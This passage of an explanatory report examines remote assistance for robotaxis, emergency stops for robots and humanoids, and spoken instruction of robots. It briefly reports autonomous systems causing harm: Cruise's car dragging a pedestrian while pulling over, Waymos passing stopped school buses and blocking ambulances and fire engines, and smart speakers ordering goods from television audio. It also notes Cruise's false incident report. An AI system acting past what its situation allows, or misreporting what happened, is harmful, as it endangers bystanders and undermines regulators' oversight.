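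Tesla was the only company to say that its staff may drive a car directly. It described this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Research on vigilance supports May Mobility's frequent breaks, though it may apply less to this work because answering requests is less monotonous than watching a dial for rare events.

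All seven companies refused to say how often their remote assistants intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because its cars resolve most of them without help. That is a good reason to publish the number of answers that changed what a car did alongside the number of requests, rather than withhold both. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The cars now need help with different things, but these percentages don't show whether they need help less often.

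### What a quarter of a second does

During a delay of 250 milliseconds, a vehicle travels this far:

*10 mph: 4.5 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 1.1 m*

*50 km/h: 13.9 m/s × 0.25 s ≈ 3.5 m*

If the video reaches a remote driver about 250 milliseconds late, she sees a car moving at 50 km/h about 3.5 metres behind its true position. Her command to brake also takes time to reach the car. If that delay is the same, the two delays together add about 7 metres to the distance the car travels while she reacts. A 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, which Markey's office cites, suggests that delays of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

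Transmission delay matters less for remote assistance than for remote driving. If an assistant studies a scene for five seconds before answering, an extra tenth of a second of delay from a distant office makes little difference. It matters more that the car checks whether her answer still fits the scene.

Markey's office and Waymo disagree about whether distance causes the longer delay from the Philippines. Waymo says the route through the network matters much more than physical distance. But light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so a signal needs at least 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 km between Manila and San Francisco. That is over half of the 100-millisecond difference between Waymo's foreign and American centres.

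Even very slow remote driving can go wrong. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays Electrek's reading of federal crash reports, lists these cases:

- In July 2025 an operator drove a car onto a kerb and into a metal fence in Austin at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 another car hit a construction barrier in Austin at 9 mph.
- In May a car hit a tree stump in Houston.
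- In August a car touched a parked SUV in Dallas at about 0.4 mph, and another hit a skip in Austin at about 1 mph.

A car travelling at 0.4 mph moves less than 5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, so delay alone is unlikely to explain the Dallas collision. The operator may have misjudged the gap while watching on a screen. Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate from these five crashes.

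### How many cars can one person help?

Consider an imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars, each of which asks for help once an hour and occupies an assistant for 30 seconds. The average number of busy assistants is

*3,000 × 1 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 25*

If requests for help are independent of one another, the number of assistants busy at any moment usually stays within about 10 of the average of 25, so a team of 70 would have plenty to spare. If every car needs help ten times as often, an average of 250 assistants are busy.

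A team of 70 can answer 140 requests a minute, or one per car about every 21 minutes. If each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving and stops until it gets one, it will wait about 15 minutes each time. More than two-thirds of the fleet would be stationary at any moment.

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. The simplest estimate divides the length of a machine's whole cycle, including the time it works alone, by the time it needs a person. In the imaginary fleet this is 3,600 ÷ 30, or 120 cars per assistant. This estimate is too high because it leaves out the time that machines spend waiting for attention. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell included that time in a simulation of one person controlling several drones, the estimate fell by up to 67% (*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*,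 2008). Most of that waiting happened because the operator had lost track of the situation.

A two-thirds cut would reduce 120 cars to 40, which is close to Waymo's ratio. Drones and cars need different kinds of help, though, so the match may be a coincidence. Software assigns each request to a robotaxi assistant, so she does not have to notice which car is in trouble, but she does have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds.

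In *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues studied a 16-hour search-and-rescue drill with remotely operated robots. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and compensated by talking to teammates who were there.

A remote assistant for a robotaxi usually has no teammate at the scene. A supervisor in the driver's seat has seen the last few minutes of the trip and felt the car brake, while a remote assistant starts watching after the situation has begun. In a 2021 review, Clare Mutzenich and colleagues argue that theories of awareness developed for people inside a car need revision for remote operators, who may also have to switch between vehicles. Recordings of the last few seconds and sound from the street could help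 assistants understand the situation. Zoox told Senator Markey that its assistants can see and hear what the car's system detects.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog developed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Company representatives later told a city hearing that the growing number of checks had lengthened response times as the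 evening went on, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, repeats Waymo's figures for the affected area. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or almost two per car. The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stoppages. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused the number of stoppages with the number of cars.

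Some of the stoppages held up emergency crews. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Firefighters had to move a third at the burning substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

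Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received most reports of problems between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars that were already stuck still needed help, and some were blocking one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS), assistants may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

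Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful but a little too simple, because the software generated the requests that overwhelmed the staff. Waymo also had a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the same hotline five times during an emergency and the company responded effectively only after a text message from the mayor.

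Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they ask for fewer confirmations. It has also trained more hotline staff and now ranks problems by urgency. Reducing the cars' requests is probably more effective than hiring hundreds of assistants for rare emergencies, but it works only for requests the company has foreseen. An earthquake could cause dark traffic signals, damaged roads, gas leaks and a failing phone network all at once. San Francisco has therefore asked the state to require emergency plans that operators test with the city.

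### The school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. By December 2025, Texas officials had reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October because a Waymo had stopped for a bus, then driven around the front of it near children who were getting off. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

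NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident involving a remote assistant on 12 January 2026, after the recall. At about 7:55 a.m. a bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped and sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them directly behind the Waymo, but there were no crashes.

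The order of events strongly suggests that the answer contributed, since the car had stopped and moved off only after receiving it, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car's perception also played a part, because a system that had confidently recognised the flashing lights and stop arms would not have needed assistance. The NTSB is also investigating the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January and, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports, one on 25 March. It is not yet known whether assistants played any part in those.

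All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. This is believable when an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much less convincing when the car requests help with a question its own system cannot settle. The Waymo could have rejected the assistant's "No" only if its system had already been more certain of the answer.

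Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Her location in Michigan makes both explanations less likely. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on. Waymo could ask these separately, or keep the car stopped until a second assistant agrees. Either change would add work for the assistants, so a company would need more capacity to get more reliable answers.

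### Robots with distant operators

People also operate robots from a distance, in some cases much as Waymo does with its cars. Telexistence, a Japanese company, makes robots that restock drinks in convenience stores. According to a 2025 report by the news site Rest of World, workers in Manila each monitor about 50 of these robots. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and controls its arm directly, which is the equivalent of driving a car remotely. The workers go straight from monitoring to direct control, without the step of giving advice that robotaxi companies rely on.

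In experiments published in 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people control a mechanical hand remotely, with a transmission delay. The participants chose to move the hand a little, wait to see the result, and then move it again. This works for picking up a dropped can, which stays put, but not for catching a glass that is already falling.

A two-legged humanoid can't pause in this way, so its onboard software must keep it balanced even while a person controls its hands. If the connection fails, the robot must also be able to stand still or sit down without help, ideally after putting down whatever it is holding.

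In October 2025, the American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried it that month, an operator in a headset controlled the robot during every chore she saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. 1X said that owners could schedule the operators' sessions, blur people in the images and make parts of the home off-limits. It planned to train the robots on what they recorded so that they could do more by themselves.

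These settings let the owner decide when and where a stranger may operate the robot, but they don't let the owner control each movement. Guests and children have even less control. A person who operates the robot to load someone's dishwasher has to see the kitchen, whereas Motional's assistants cannot see or hear inside the car.

Operating home robots remotely also takes far more labour than assisting self-driving cars. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour of remote operation a day, the company would need 1,250 operators working eight hours without a break, compared with 25 busy assistants for the imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars. Makers of home robots therefore have a strong incentive to automate the chores.

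### Does remote help mean that the cars are not autonomous?

Markey's office argues that frequent help from people would undermine the companies' claims that their vehicles are autonomous, even if those people never drive the vehicles themselves. Waymo (2026) replies that its assistants give advice and do not control the car. A human driver who phones her office about a closed road is still driving, and SAE's definition of Level 4 likewise allows a vehicle to receive remote assistance.

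Waymo's figures support its reply as far as steering is concerned. Seventy people could not secretly be driving a fleet of 3,000 cars, even if most of the cars were parked. The company also says that its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, which allows a rough upper limit on human help:

*70 assistants × 168 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 4,000,000 miles ≈ 10.6 seconds per mile*

At an average of 20 mph, a car takes three minutes to drive a mile. Even if every assistant were helping one car at a time, day and night, cars would be getting human help for at most about 6% of their driving time.

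Markey's office has a stronger case about the service as a whole, because a company can depend on people to keep its cars moving and out of the way even if the cars drive themselves. Aurora told the senator that its lorries would make themselves safe if a request for help went unanswered, for instance by leaving the motorway. A robotaxi that stops and waits may avoid a collision, but it has not finished its trip, and in San Francisco it could block an ambulance. Stopping can also do harm directly, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash in 2023.

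The more often a self-driving car needs a decisive answer from remote staff, the more it depends on them. A car that needs one once a month and a car that needs one every ten minutes could both be Level 4, but the second would be far more exposed to a staff shortage or a wrong answer. Waymo told Markey that it already tracks requests by city and time of day, and that the rate per mile has fallen substantially. It has not published the figures others would need to check this.

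## Stopping a machine safely

A remote assistant may take seconds to answer, so a machine near people also needs ways to stop without one. Stopping a robot arm on a fixed base is fairly simple, but a car may have traffic behind it, and a two-legged robot has to stay upright.

### Five kinds of stop

Suppose a robot arm swings towards a worker packing boxes beside it. She might press a red button or shout, or a sensor might detect her before she reacts. The table adds two less obvious kinds of stop.

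| Kind of stop | Who or what can trigger it | Does it depend on the AI software that moves the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Anyone who can reach the button | No |
| Protective stop | A sensor that detects a person or a breached limit | Usually not |
| Spoken "stop" | Anyone the machine can hear | Usually yes |
| Withdrawn permission | An operator, employer or regulator | Yes, if that software checks the permission |
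| Retreat to a minimal risk condition | The vehicle's own system, sometimes at a person's request | Yes, unless a backup system takes over |

ABB, which makes industrial robots, defines an emergency stop as a state that overrides all other robot controls, cuts power to the motors and lasts until someone resets it by hand. One person can trigger it by hand, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*. The stop button normally acts through its own safety circuit, so it still works if the AI model has frozen or is issuing bad commands.

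Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. A protective stop happens automatically, for example when a worker breaks a beam of light or steps on a pressure mat. A light beam needs no AI, but a camera that has to recognise a person usually does. The stop then depends on a learned model, even if a different model moves the arm.

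A spoken "stop" can fail in more ways than a button can. The microphone has to pick up the word over factory noise, the software has to distinguish it from "don't stop", and the model controlling the robot has to act on it. Shouting is quick and needs no training, but it can't replace a button.

Someone may also withdraw a robot's permission to operate when nothing is wrong with it. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard and notes that halting partway through a physical action can create its own risks. A robot holding a pan of hot oil, for example, should put it down before stopping. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments during testing and comparing the robot's behavior with an approved plan. California's freeway ban on Waymo was a withdrawal of permission, and it would have been dangerous for the cars to stop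 in the fast lane when it took effect.

### Stop categories

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power.

| Category | How the robot halts | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brakes as fast as possible | Cut at once |
| 1 | Slows under control | Cut once the robot is still |
| 2 | Slows under control | Stays on |

Many industrial arms have brakes that clamp when the power fails, so a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power, holds them in place. The arm can leave its programmed path while stopping because each joint brakes as fast as it can, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A Category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but relies on the motors working for a moment longer.

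According to the engineering guide *Stop Categories*, the main international and American standards allow only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, although a Canadian standard also permits Category 2. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it could start moving again if its controller failed. Manufacturers can choose between the permitted categories, so the emergency stop button can work differently on different robots. It triggers Category 0 by default on ABB's arm and Category 1 on Universal Robots' arms, which use Category 2 for stops triggered by sensors.

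Category 2 is convenient when people walk in and out of a robot's space all day. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes that keeping the power on allows a quicker restart and causes less wear. The robot may restart by itself once its sensors detect nobody in the space, so their coverage is important. If they miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, the robot could start moving without warning.

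### How far away must people be?

A protective stop works only if the robot detects a person early enough. The basic rule is

*S = K × T + C*

where *S* is the minimum distance, *K* the person's approach speed, *T* the time from detection until the machine is still, and *C* a margin. Safety standards usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the robot takes 0.5 seconds to stop, she covers

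*1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m*

The robot may also be moving towards her. If it travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds, it moves another 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres before it stops. With a margin of 0.2 metres for sensor error, it has to start stopping when she is 1.3 metres away.

A robot can also slow down when someone enters an outer zone and stop only if that person comes closer, as OSHA describes. Slowing down reduces both how far the robot moves before it stops and how long it takes to stop. But a child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in half a second, so a distance calculated for factory workers may be too short for a home.

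### Why cutting the power makes a humanoid fall

A standing humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting the forces in its ankles, knees and hips. If the power goes off, its joints may slacken and its legs may fold. Brakes could lock the joints instead, but the robot could then no longer move them to keep its balance on two small feet. A study group report on humanoid standards from IEEE (2025), an engineering association, explains that locking the joints and cutting the power is a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but that engineers must assume a locked humanoid is unstable.

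Momentum makes stopping harder. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, a robot moving at speed *v* can halt in one step only if it puts its foot this far ahead of its centre of mass:

*x = v × √(h/g)*

Here *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². For a small humanoid with *h* = 0.7 metres, the step is 27 centimetres at 1 m/s but 80 centimetres at 3 m/s. The robot can't step 80 centimetres, so it needs several steps to slow down. Its stopping time in the separation rule therefore depends on what it was doing when someone pressed the button. If a robot 1.7 metres tall falls, it can hit someone 1.7 metres from its feet, which is beyond the 1.3 metres calculated above.

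Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping controller for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid. In simulation, the controller brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting combinations of posture and speed, which were based on human movements. It succeeded more than 94% of the time below 2 m/s, but reached its limit at around 2 to 3 m/s. The movements were not a sample of factory work, so the result does not predict how often a warehouse robot would fall.

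Long and colleagues also triggered the stop ten times in each of 59 simulated routines, such as dancing, fighting and running, at especially risky moments. The stop failed in 9 of 510 attempts on the routines that their software rated easiest to stop, and in 45 of 50 on those it rated hardest. Software that predicts falls this well could let a robot avoid most of the movements that lead to them.

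This kind of failure does not fit the usual way of certifying safety equipment. Universal Robots' stop functions are certified at Performance Level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. But a balancing robot can fall during a stop even when every part works, because staying upright depends on its posture, its speed and the floor. IEEE therefore argues that standards should also measure how often a stop succeeds, but no accepted test for this exists yet.

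### Falling well, kneeling or using wheels

Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid to recover its balance if it can and otherwise to collapse onto itself like an imploding building, its founder told the Wall Street Journal in the article carried by Mint. A controlled collapse does not remove the energy of a fall. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about

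*80 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 630 joules*

which is as much as an 80 kg person carries when running at 14 km/h. Resistance in the joints can absorb some of this energy, and falling inwards keeps the rest closer to the robot's own feet. Someone kneeling to tie a shoelace beside it could still get hurt.

A robot could instead kneel or sit before its power goes off. This fits Category 1, because the robot uses its motors to reach a pose that it can hold without them. But kneeling or sitting takes time, and the fault that prompted the stop may have disabled a knee. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had the robot finish standing, with both feet on the ground and its arms raised. Standing like this presumably needs power, so it would not by itself meet the usual requirement for an emergency stop. They also trained a monitor to estimate continuously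 whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot can stop itself before it reaches a position from which it can't stop safely.

IEEE's study group proposes ranking robots by how they respond to a stop or a loss of power. The lowest level is an immediate power cut. The next three levels are braking the joints, curling up, and planning a safe movement around nearby people. At the highest level, the robot always holds itself so that a collapse would not endanger anyone.

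Putting a robot on wheels avoids most of the risk that it will fall over when stopped. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". But such a base can't climb ordinary stairs.

A separate safety computer helps decide when a machine should stop. NVIDIA launched one for robots in June 2026, and Agility is building it into the system its humanoid Digit uses to detect people. An NVIDIA director told the Journal that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" must communicate often. This could prevent needless stops, since the safety computer could take the robot's intended action into account. But the more the safety computer relies on information from the main computer, the less it protects against the main computer's mistakes. It also can't keep the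 robot upright during a stop.

Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at an industry conference that humanoids lacked even a simple red button that stops them, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. The International Organization for Standardization does not expect to publish its safety standard for balancing robots until 2028.

### Why a stopped car can be dangerous

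Other vehicles can hit a stopped car, so it should reach its minimal risk condition in the safest place the fault allows. If the steering fails, the car may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. If it can still steer, it should usually pull onto the shoulder. If one of several sensors is dirty, it may be safer to continue slowly to the next exit.

Suppose Ana's robotaxi stops just past a bend on a motorway, where the drivers behind first see it from 80 metres away. At 108 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a driver needs about 109 metres to stop. She uses 45 of the 80 metres before she starts braking and hits the robotaxi at

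*√(30² − 2 × 7 × 35) ≈ 20 m/s*

or about 73 km/h. This is why carmakers want their vehicles to leave the lane. In a crash in San Francisco, though, leaving the lane was the wrong response.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

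Pulling over after a minor collision clears the road, but the car must be able to detect whether anyone is in the way. Cruise's car lost track of a person it had just hit, then relied on the same faulty picture of the scene when it planned how to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired, later concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

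Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to update their software so that they would stay where they were after similar crashes. Cars that stay put more often will block more traffic, but that seems reasonable when a car can't rule out that someone is underneath it.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

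### Robotaxis in the way of emergency crews

A stationary car can endanger people by getting in the way of emergency services. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance and blocked fire engines. That was an extreme case, but federal regulators found the problem elsewhere too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a letter dated 8 July 2026 in which NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones.

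NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning that the design is inadequate even if nothing has broken. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This is fair for a large urban fleet, because a thousand cars will regularly meet fire engines on calls even if each car seldom does. NHTSA did not name a company in its letter, though The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo. The agency wanted solutions by the end of July.

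Reports of blocked crews continued. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that on 14 September a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo blocking a fire engine that was trying to turn into the hotel's driveway, and that a human supervisor had to intervene.

Texas will require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. That limit would cover the 40-minute ambulance delay in San Francisco but not a ten-minute delay to a fire engine, even though a fire can spread through a room in less than ten minutes.

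### Who should hold the stop?

A robot's co-workers have the strongest claim to an emergency stop, because they are close to the robot, can be trained and may be the people it is about to hit. For workers who program a robot from inside its safety zone, OSHA also describes a handheld switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position, and no faster than 25 centimetres a second. A startled worker may let go or clench her fist, and either action stops the robot, whereas an ordinary button helps only if she manages to press it.

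A robotaxi passenger has a weaker claim to an immediate stop, because a panicked or drunk passenger could halt the car in a fast lane. Still, Elliot Slade had good reason to want one when he feared for his life as his Waymo drove through a construction zone. Waymo lets passengers ask the car to pull over, and its software then chooses the place. This is safer on most trips, but a passenger like Slade has to rely on the system whose driving frightened him. A button that also called a staff member immediately would give passengers another way to get help.

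Whether bystanders should be able to stop a machine depends on its speed and weight. Stopping a small delivery robot on a pavement does little harm, so a large button on its lid would be sensible. Bystanders cannot reach a car moving at 50 km/h, and a false alarm would endanger the drivers behind it. After the Cruise car stopped, people nearby had no way to tell it to stay still. A control on the outside of a stationary car could let bystanders do this with little risk to traffic.

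Police officers need to be able to stop a vehicle, and the car has to recognise a genuine instruction. Firefighters and ambulance crews more often need the car to get out of their way. The crew in Austin needed a quick way to move the Waymo, either by driving it themselves or by reaching someone who could, so a stop button would not have helped them.

The fleet operator can see problems across many vehicles and halt them all, which is valuable if a software update turns out to be dangerous. The EU will require this kind of remote stop for some robots as part of a "supervisory function". But one mistaken command, or one hacker, could leave a thousand cars standing in the streets of Los Angeles. A staged stop, in which cars finish their trips or park before shutting down, would usually be safer. Remote commands can't arrive when the phone network is down, so operators also have to decide whether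 a machine should stop when it loses its connection.

### False stops, late stops and misuse

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *F* the harm that an unnecessary stop would do. Stopping is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)F*, or

*p > F / (F + H)*

If a needless stop does 1% as much harm as the accident would, the machine should stop whenever the danger is more than about 1% likely. This is usually the case for a robot arm, where a needless stop loses a few seconds of production. If a needless stop does a quarter as much harm, as it might for a car in fast traffic, the threshold rises to 20%. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm the danger reduces false alarms, but a person walking towards the robot gets 16 centimetres closer every tenth of a second.

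Long and colleagues had to make a similar choice about when their humanoid should try to stay upright. It attempts to stop on its feet only if two separate estimates have been favourable at every recent reading. Otherwise, it collapses with its joints damped. Of the stops this rule allowed, 99.78% succeeded, and it allowed only 3.89% of those that would have failed. If both figures refer to the same 179,650 simulated starts, the rule allowed about 113,000 stops, although more than 173,000 would have succeeded. The robot would then have collapsed unnecessarily in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed standing. This caution protects people from a robot toppling at full height, but an unnecessary collapse can also hurt someone.

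Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a vendor with an interest in selling such systems, argues that robots should slow down, reroute or pause instead of making a full emergency stop by default. The argument is sound for protective stops, because workers who lose time to constant false alarms have a reason to tape over a sensor or switch it off. But it is a poor argument for weakening the red emergency stop button, since a person who presses it may have seen something the robot has not detected.

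People can also exploit a machine's readiness to stop. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and asked its passenger for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people surrounded and burned several Waymos. A car must not push through a crowd, so trapped passengers need to be able to quickly reach someone who can call the police.

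## Telling a machine what to do by speech, gesture and signs

A stop button can only tell a machine to stop. Someone who wants it to wait, go around an obstacle or leave one plate on the table has to use words, gestures or signs, which the machine has to interpret.

### Words, meaning and authority

When a man in an orange vest raises his palm towards a robotaxi, the car has to recognise the gesture, work out what it means in that street, and decide whether he is entitled to give the order. A robot that clears tables faces the same problems when someone tells it to "leave it".

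| Problem | Ana's robotaxi | The table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Is that a raised palm? | Was the word "leave" or "clean"? |
| Meaning | Is he stopping this lane, stopping the next one, or greeting a colleague? | Which object is "it"? |
| Authority | Is he in charge of the lane? | Is the speaker the owner, a guest or a voice on television? |

Each problem needs a different remedy. A better camera helps the car see the man's palm but doesn't help it identify him. In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego repeated the words "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse", and viewers complained that their Amazon speakers had tried to order one. The speakers recognised the words and roughly what they meant, but did not check whether anyone in the room had asked for anything.

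The authority a person needs should depend on the request. Almost anyone should be able to make a kitchen robot put down a knife, but only a few people should be able to make it unlock the front door.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a model that answers questions about pictures. Engineers then train it on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control, until it produces movements where it used to produce words. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, a paper from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence and two universities, describe such a model as a probability distribution:

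*p(next movements | camera images, joint positions, instruction)*

The model takes in the current images, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and the instruction. It outputs a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new images.

An instruction to a trained robot is one of the inputs that make some movements more likely than others. The robot does not check its movements against the instruction as it would against a rule. "Don't touch the glass" works only to the extent that training has linked those words to movements that avoid glasses. An engineer who needs certainty has to add a separate limit, such as a zone that the arm can't enter.

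Models of this kind handle short commands such as "pick up the cup" well, but do worse with a request like "make me a vegetarian sandwich, I'm allergic to pickles", which involves several steps and an ingredient to leave out. Shi and colleagues split the work between two models. The upper model takes in the scene and the whole request and produces a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the lower model turns into movement. The upper model runs again after one second or as soon as the user speaks. The lower model runs much more often because it has to react to changes during the movement, such as when lettuce slips.

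### Correcting a robot in mid-task

If the robot is carrying a bowl to the rubbish bin and Ana says "that's not trash", software transcribes her words and the upper model runs immediately. Because the model receives the camera images as well as the text, it can connect "that" with the bowl in the gripper and issue a command to put it down. The model can also answer her aloud. If she interrupts with "leave it alone", she can later signal that the robot may resume its earlier task.

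Few recordings exist of people interrupting robots, so Shi and colleagues created training examples. They cut recordings of robots at work into clips of one to three seconds, each showing one skill, then had another AI model generate what a person might have said just before each clip. For a clip of a robot picking up a KitKat, it might generate "Can you get me something sweet?" A version of the system trained without these generated exchanges ignored remarks such as "this is not trash" and added forbidden ingredients, including pickles.

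The researchers tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running judged whether each short command fitted both the request and the scene. On average, the system was more than 40% more accurate than GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, in the same role. GPT-4o often lost track of the situation once the robot started moving, and at one point told it to "pick up bermuda triangle". The lower model alone did not respond to corrections.

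GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this gap is a poor guide to how newer general-purpose models would do. A more lasting result is that the robot carried out the short commands almost flawlessly when a human expert replaced the upper model. Most of its failures with the upper model therefore came from choosing the wrong command, not from carrying it out badly. The robot had trained on these tasks, however. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, combined the two levels in a single model and worked in homes absent from its training data.

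Google takes the two-level approach in Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans, talks to people and passes commands to a separate movement model. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that, when tracking a task's progress on video, it correctly identified which fifth of the task a frame belonged to 57.4% of the time. It found critical moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, that error amounts to about 48 millilitres, or a quarter of a small cup. These are the company's own measurements, but they show why "stop when it's full" is still hard for a robot to follow.

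### When a robot should ask

A spoken instruction can be audible but ambiguous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. If the robot never asks which bowl the person means, it will sometimes choose the metal one, but a robot that asks about every instruction is tiresome.

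Language models can score each possible action, but the scores are often overconfident. Ren and colleagues correct for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the scores the model gave to right answers in the past.

1. The researchers collect a calibration set of 400 example situations and mark the right next step in each. For single-step tasks, this took them about an hour and a half.
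2. For each situation, the model proposes four possible steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives all five a score. The scores add up to 1.
3. The researchers note the score that the right step received each time, and set the threshold so that the desired share of right steps reaches it.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold.
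5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

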